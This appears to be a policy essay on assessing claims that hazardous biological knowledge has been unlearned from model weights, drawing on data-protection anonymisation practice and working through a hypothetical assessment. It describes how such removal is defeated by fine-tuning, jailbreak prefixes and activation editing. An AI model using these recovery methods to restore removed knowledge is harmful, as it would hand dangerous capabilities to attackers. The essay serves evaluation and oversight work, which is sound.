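Each trial has to be a complete attack. A thousand answers from one fine-tuned model test that model thoroughly, but they count as only one trial of fine-tuning. Real attackers also copy one another, so their successes aren't independent, and one published method may work for all of them. The bound applies only to the kind of attack the testers repeated.

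Cost limits how many attempts testers can make. They can automate 300,000 prompting attempts, but the same number of fine-tuning runs, at 100 dollars each, would cost 30 million dollars. Counting failed attempts can therefore support a claim about API customers, but a claim about open weights also needs other evidence, such as a comparison with a model that never learned the knowledge and an examination of how the developer trained the tested model.

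### Whether severity should lower the threshold

Regulators differ on whether more harmful disclosures call for a stricter threshold. The EDPB considers what identified data would be worth to an attacker, which it distinguishes from how sensitive the data is. A person's hobby, for example, may be valuable to advertisers without being sensitive. The European Medicines Agency tells companies to consider how much a disclosure would invade privacy when they set the threshold.

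The case for a stricter threshold is that the same probability can mean very different amounts of harm. Suppose a regulator will accept an expected 0.1 deaths from a release and assumes that one in 100 recoveries leads to an attack. The highest acceptable chance of a recovery is then:

maximum chance = 0.1 / (0.01 × deaths in one attack)

The limit is 1% for an attack that kills 1,000 people and 0.001% for one that kills a million. These inputs are invented, but any plausible set would give a much lower limit for a pandemic virus than for a poison that can kill a few people.

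One objection is that nobody can verify such limits. With 1,000 attackers, testers would need about 300 million failed trials to show a combined chance below 0.001%. A second is that the inputs are guesses, and a developer could pass a failing model by lowering the estimated number of deaths. A third is that severity has no bearing on whether the information is still in the weights.

The first two objections are reasons to keep the formula out of individual assessments, but they don't justify using one limit for everything. A regulator or an independent body could define a few broad classes of harm, each with its own limit, before anyone tests a model. If the tests can't show that a model meets the limit for its class, the assessor should record a verdict of "not shown" rather than relax the limit to suit the available evidence. The third objection is correct about the fact of removal, so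 the record should state the measured results separately from the limit.

### Whether to compare recovery with other sources

A developer may argue that an attacker could find the same knowledge elsewhere for less. If restoring a procedure costs 3,000 dollars and a library book explains it for 30, the model hardly helps the attacker. In data protection law, the EDPB similarly disregards inferences that someone could draw from general knowledge. Comparing costs also stops assessors from spending effort on facts everyone knows.

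But a procedure is still in the weights if it also appears in a book, just as a telephone number is still personal data if it appears in a directory. Developers can also abuse the comparison by pointing to each other's models, so that no single release ever seems to make a difference. And the price of the book may leave out most of the work an attacker would have to do without the model, since the model may be valuable because it has already brought scattered pieces together.

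The price comparison is therefore useful for deciding whether to release a model, but it shouldn't change the verdict on removal. If the knowledge is easy to find elsewhere, the developer can say so and publish the model without claiming to have removed anything.

### A hypothetical assessment

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer has tried to remove 40 dangerous biological procedures from a model with 8 billion weights. It considers publishing the weights at the end of 2026 and makes this claim, following the template:

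*Nobody with up to 100,000 dollars, six months, published texts and a current AI agent can recover any of the 40 listed procedures from the published weights of version 1.0 before 1 January 2029.*

Before testing begins, an independent assessor decides what counts as a recovery. The model must write out the procedure, with no errors the attacker couldn't correct, in at least eight of ten runs. The recovery counts against the claim if a comparison model that never learned the procedures writes out the procedure in no more than two of ten runs after the same attack. Because the procedures could cause very many deaths, the assessor also sets a limit of 1% on the chance that anyone covered by the claim succeeds.

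| Attack | Recovered from the tested model | Recovered from the comparison model | Counted against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 |
| Compressing the weights to four bits | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on published background papers, for 500 dollars | 3 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning on the best material, for 100,000 dollars | 9 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 3 |

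The net recovery from the cheaper fine-tuning attack is only (3 − 1) / (40 − 1), or about 5%, but the model reliably supplied two procedures that the attack had not taught it. The exception for lucky guesses doesn't apply, because an attacker could use the consistency of the answers to tell which ones to trust. The model wrote nearly the same text for these two procedures in every run, whereas most of its wrong answers changed. The assessor therefore rejects the claim.

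The developer might offer to take the three recovered procedures off the list and claim to have removed the other 37 from the model. The assessor shouldn't accept this without new tests, because the developer would be choosing the list to fit the results. A slightly different attack might also recover some of the other 37.

To inform the decision whether to publish the model, the assessor adds that it supplies nine procedures after the 100,000-dollar attack, while another company's public model supplies eight. Publishing it would therefore give a well-funded attacker little extra help. The developer may take this into account, but it still can't say that it removed the knowledge.

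Now suppose the developer keeps the weights and offers the same model through an API without fine-tuning. It makes a narrower claim, that no customer can obtain any of the 40 procedures by prompting before 1 January 2028. Testers run 60,000 automated attacks, each with hundreds of prompts, and none succeeds. The upper bound for one attack is 3/60,000, or 0.005%. The assessor expects no more than 200 customers to make a serious attempt in that time:

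1 − (1 − 0.00005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

The result just meets the limit, so the assessor accepts the claim for API customers. The claim would not hold for everyone. If the assessor puts the chance that somebody steals the weights at 2%, the risk from theft alone exceeds the limit, because a thief could restore two procedures for $500. The assessor records that the developer has suppressed the procedures for API customers but has not removed them.

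### The written record

Under data protection law, organisations should be able to show how they reached such a verdict. The EDPB wants them to document the anonymisation and the tests, and keep the documents. The ICO requires them to document and justify a decision that data is anonymous.

The record for clinical reports is more standardised. The European Medicines Agency publishes each company's anonymisation report alongside the clinical documents. The agency's *Summary of changes to the ‘External guidance’* (2025) adds a mandatory form for this report, and its *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024) cover documents for both the EU and Canada. Health Canada also has the company prepare a version of the report without personal information for publication.

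For a removal claim, the record could similarly have a full version for the assessor and a public one without the dangerous details. It would contain:

- the exact claim and a digital fingerprint of the weights that the testers examined
- the list of removed items, which the public version would replace with topics
- the people whom the assessor considered, and the reasons for leaving anyone out
- the pass mark, the date when the assessor set it and who approved it
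- every attack, including those that failed or that the testers abandoned, with its budget and training material
- the results for each item, next to those of the comparison model, with the margin of error
- who tested the model, who paid them and what the developer withheld from them
- the verdict, its end date and the events that would reopen it

The date of the pass mark matters because a developer that has already seen the results can always choose a threshold that those results meet. Readers also need the number of failed attacks to calculate an upper bound.

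### Who should run the tests

A developer has the best access to its model and the strongest reason to want a pass. There is a similar conflict in the search data case. Recipients of the data must pass external audits, but Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* that DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, asks who checks the cost and filter figures Google reports about itself. The same question applies to a developer's figures for how much dangerous text it filtered out.

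Independent testers depend on the developer too. The Commission's team worked with a sample of search data that Google supplied, and Ted complains of surprising delays and arbitrary technical limits. Testers of a model similarly need the developer to supply the original version, a comparison model if one exists, and details of the training. If the developer refuses, the assessor should record the refusal and draw a more cautious conclusion.

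It also helps to include testers who would like the claim to fail. Google had a commercial reason to find weaknesses in the Commission's method, and some of its findings were useful. The Commission's team responded to Google's experiments by removing sponsored results, making locations less precise and raising the minimum group size. A competitor or a sceptical research group could play this role for a model. But such testers are biased too, so they should have to demonstrate to the assessor any knowledge they claim to have recovered. All testers need secure facilities, because a successful test produces a model with dangerous knowledge. They should delete that model afterwards or store it as carefully as the original.

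### What reopens a verdict

The EDPB observes that identification typically becomes more likely over time, so a verdict needs regular review. The Commission will review its search data measures every two years and can reopen the case earlier if the facts change, for instance if independent tests show that the anonymisation doesn't work.

For a removal claim, four kinds of change should lead to a new assessment:

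- **New attacks**: somebody publishes a better way of restoring knowledge, or an old method starts to work on this type of model.
- **New data**: an earlier checkpoint leaks, or somebody releases training material that used to be hard to find.
- **New recipients**: the developer opens a fine-tuning service, gives a partner the weights or publishes them.
- **Cheaper AI agents**: an agent can carry out an attack that used to require an expert, or can collect scattered papers at little cost.

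The assessor doesn't have to repeat every test each time. If the developer in the example opened a fine-tuning service, the existing results would already show that its customers could recover two procedures for 500 dollars.

### A safety margin for weights that nobody can recall

If a claim about an API fails, the provider can add filters, suspend the service or replace the model. The search data measures also allow corrections, because recipients must delete each batch after 13 months and lose access if they break the rules. A developer that has published weights can correct its claim and warn people, but it cannot recall the copies already downloaded. Future attackers will work on the same file with better tools, so the removal has to withstand stronger attacks than are possible today.

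The EDPB recommends safety margins for assessments that depend on what particular entities can do, but it doesn't say how large they should be. One way to set a margin for falling costs is:

test budget = attacker's budget × 2^(years until the end date / years in which costs halve)

If the cost of an attack halves every year, an attack that costs 400,000 dollars at the end of 2026 will cost 100,000 dollars at the end of 2028. The testers in the example spent only 100,000 dollars on their largest attack, so even a clean result would not have supported the claim for the whole period it covers. The halving time is an assumption and should appear in the record.

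Giving testers more money doesn't account for attacks that nobody has invented yet. Assessors can partly account for these by giving testers advantages that current attackers lack, such as the original model, the developer's notes on how it removed the knowledge, or the correct text of half the procedures to train the model on before testing it on the other half. A model that withstands these tests is more likely to withstand a new attack, but nobody can quantify how much more likely.

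A margin protects the claim only until its end date, and the weights will still be available afterwards, so the developer must also decide whether it would accept people recovering the knowledge after that date. Accepting this may be reasonable for a software flaw that everyone will have repaired by then. It is much harder to defend for a method of making a virus more transmissible, which may be just as dangerous in twenty years.

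### What developers publish, and a real claim

Developers' public statements contain much less than this. Anthropic has published a filtering result, and OpenAI has published its fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss. But EleutherAI observed that the providers who reported filtering had not described how they did it. Companies that submit clinical reports in the EU have to explain more than that about how they disguised patients' ages. Without a description of the filtering, an outsider can't tell what a model never learned.

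Li and colleagues claimed that models unlearned with RMU lack the hazardous knowledge even after a jailbreak. This claim has had more outside testing than most, but it leaves important parts of the template unfilled.

| Part of the claim | What Li and colleagues specified |
|---|---|
| What was removed | "Hazardous knowledge", which they measured with the WMDP questions |
| From which release | Models unlearned with RMU, including a published version of Zephyr-7B |
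| Against whom | People who jailbreak the model |
| With what resources | No limit in the claim, but the jailbreak test used two questions and 2,500 search steps |
| Until when | No date |

The Zephyr model's weights are public, so the assessment has to include people who can change them. Łucki and colleagues fully restored the model's biology score by editing its activations, without training it on any text, so the attack is very unlikely to have taught it the subject. The attack takes few resources and no dangerous material. The statement therefore fails as a claim of removal for this model, whatever the assessor thinks about severity or a safety margin.

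The narrower claim about jailbreaks is harder to judge. With an adversarial prefix, the model chose the right letter about half the time, but its written answers were hardly better than guesses. This supports a claim of suppression, but the average could hide a few questions that the model answers correctly every time. The verdict on suppression should be "not shown" until someone tests the written answers question by question and repeats the test on a model that never learned the subject.
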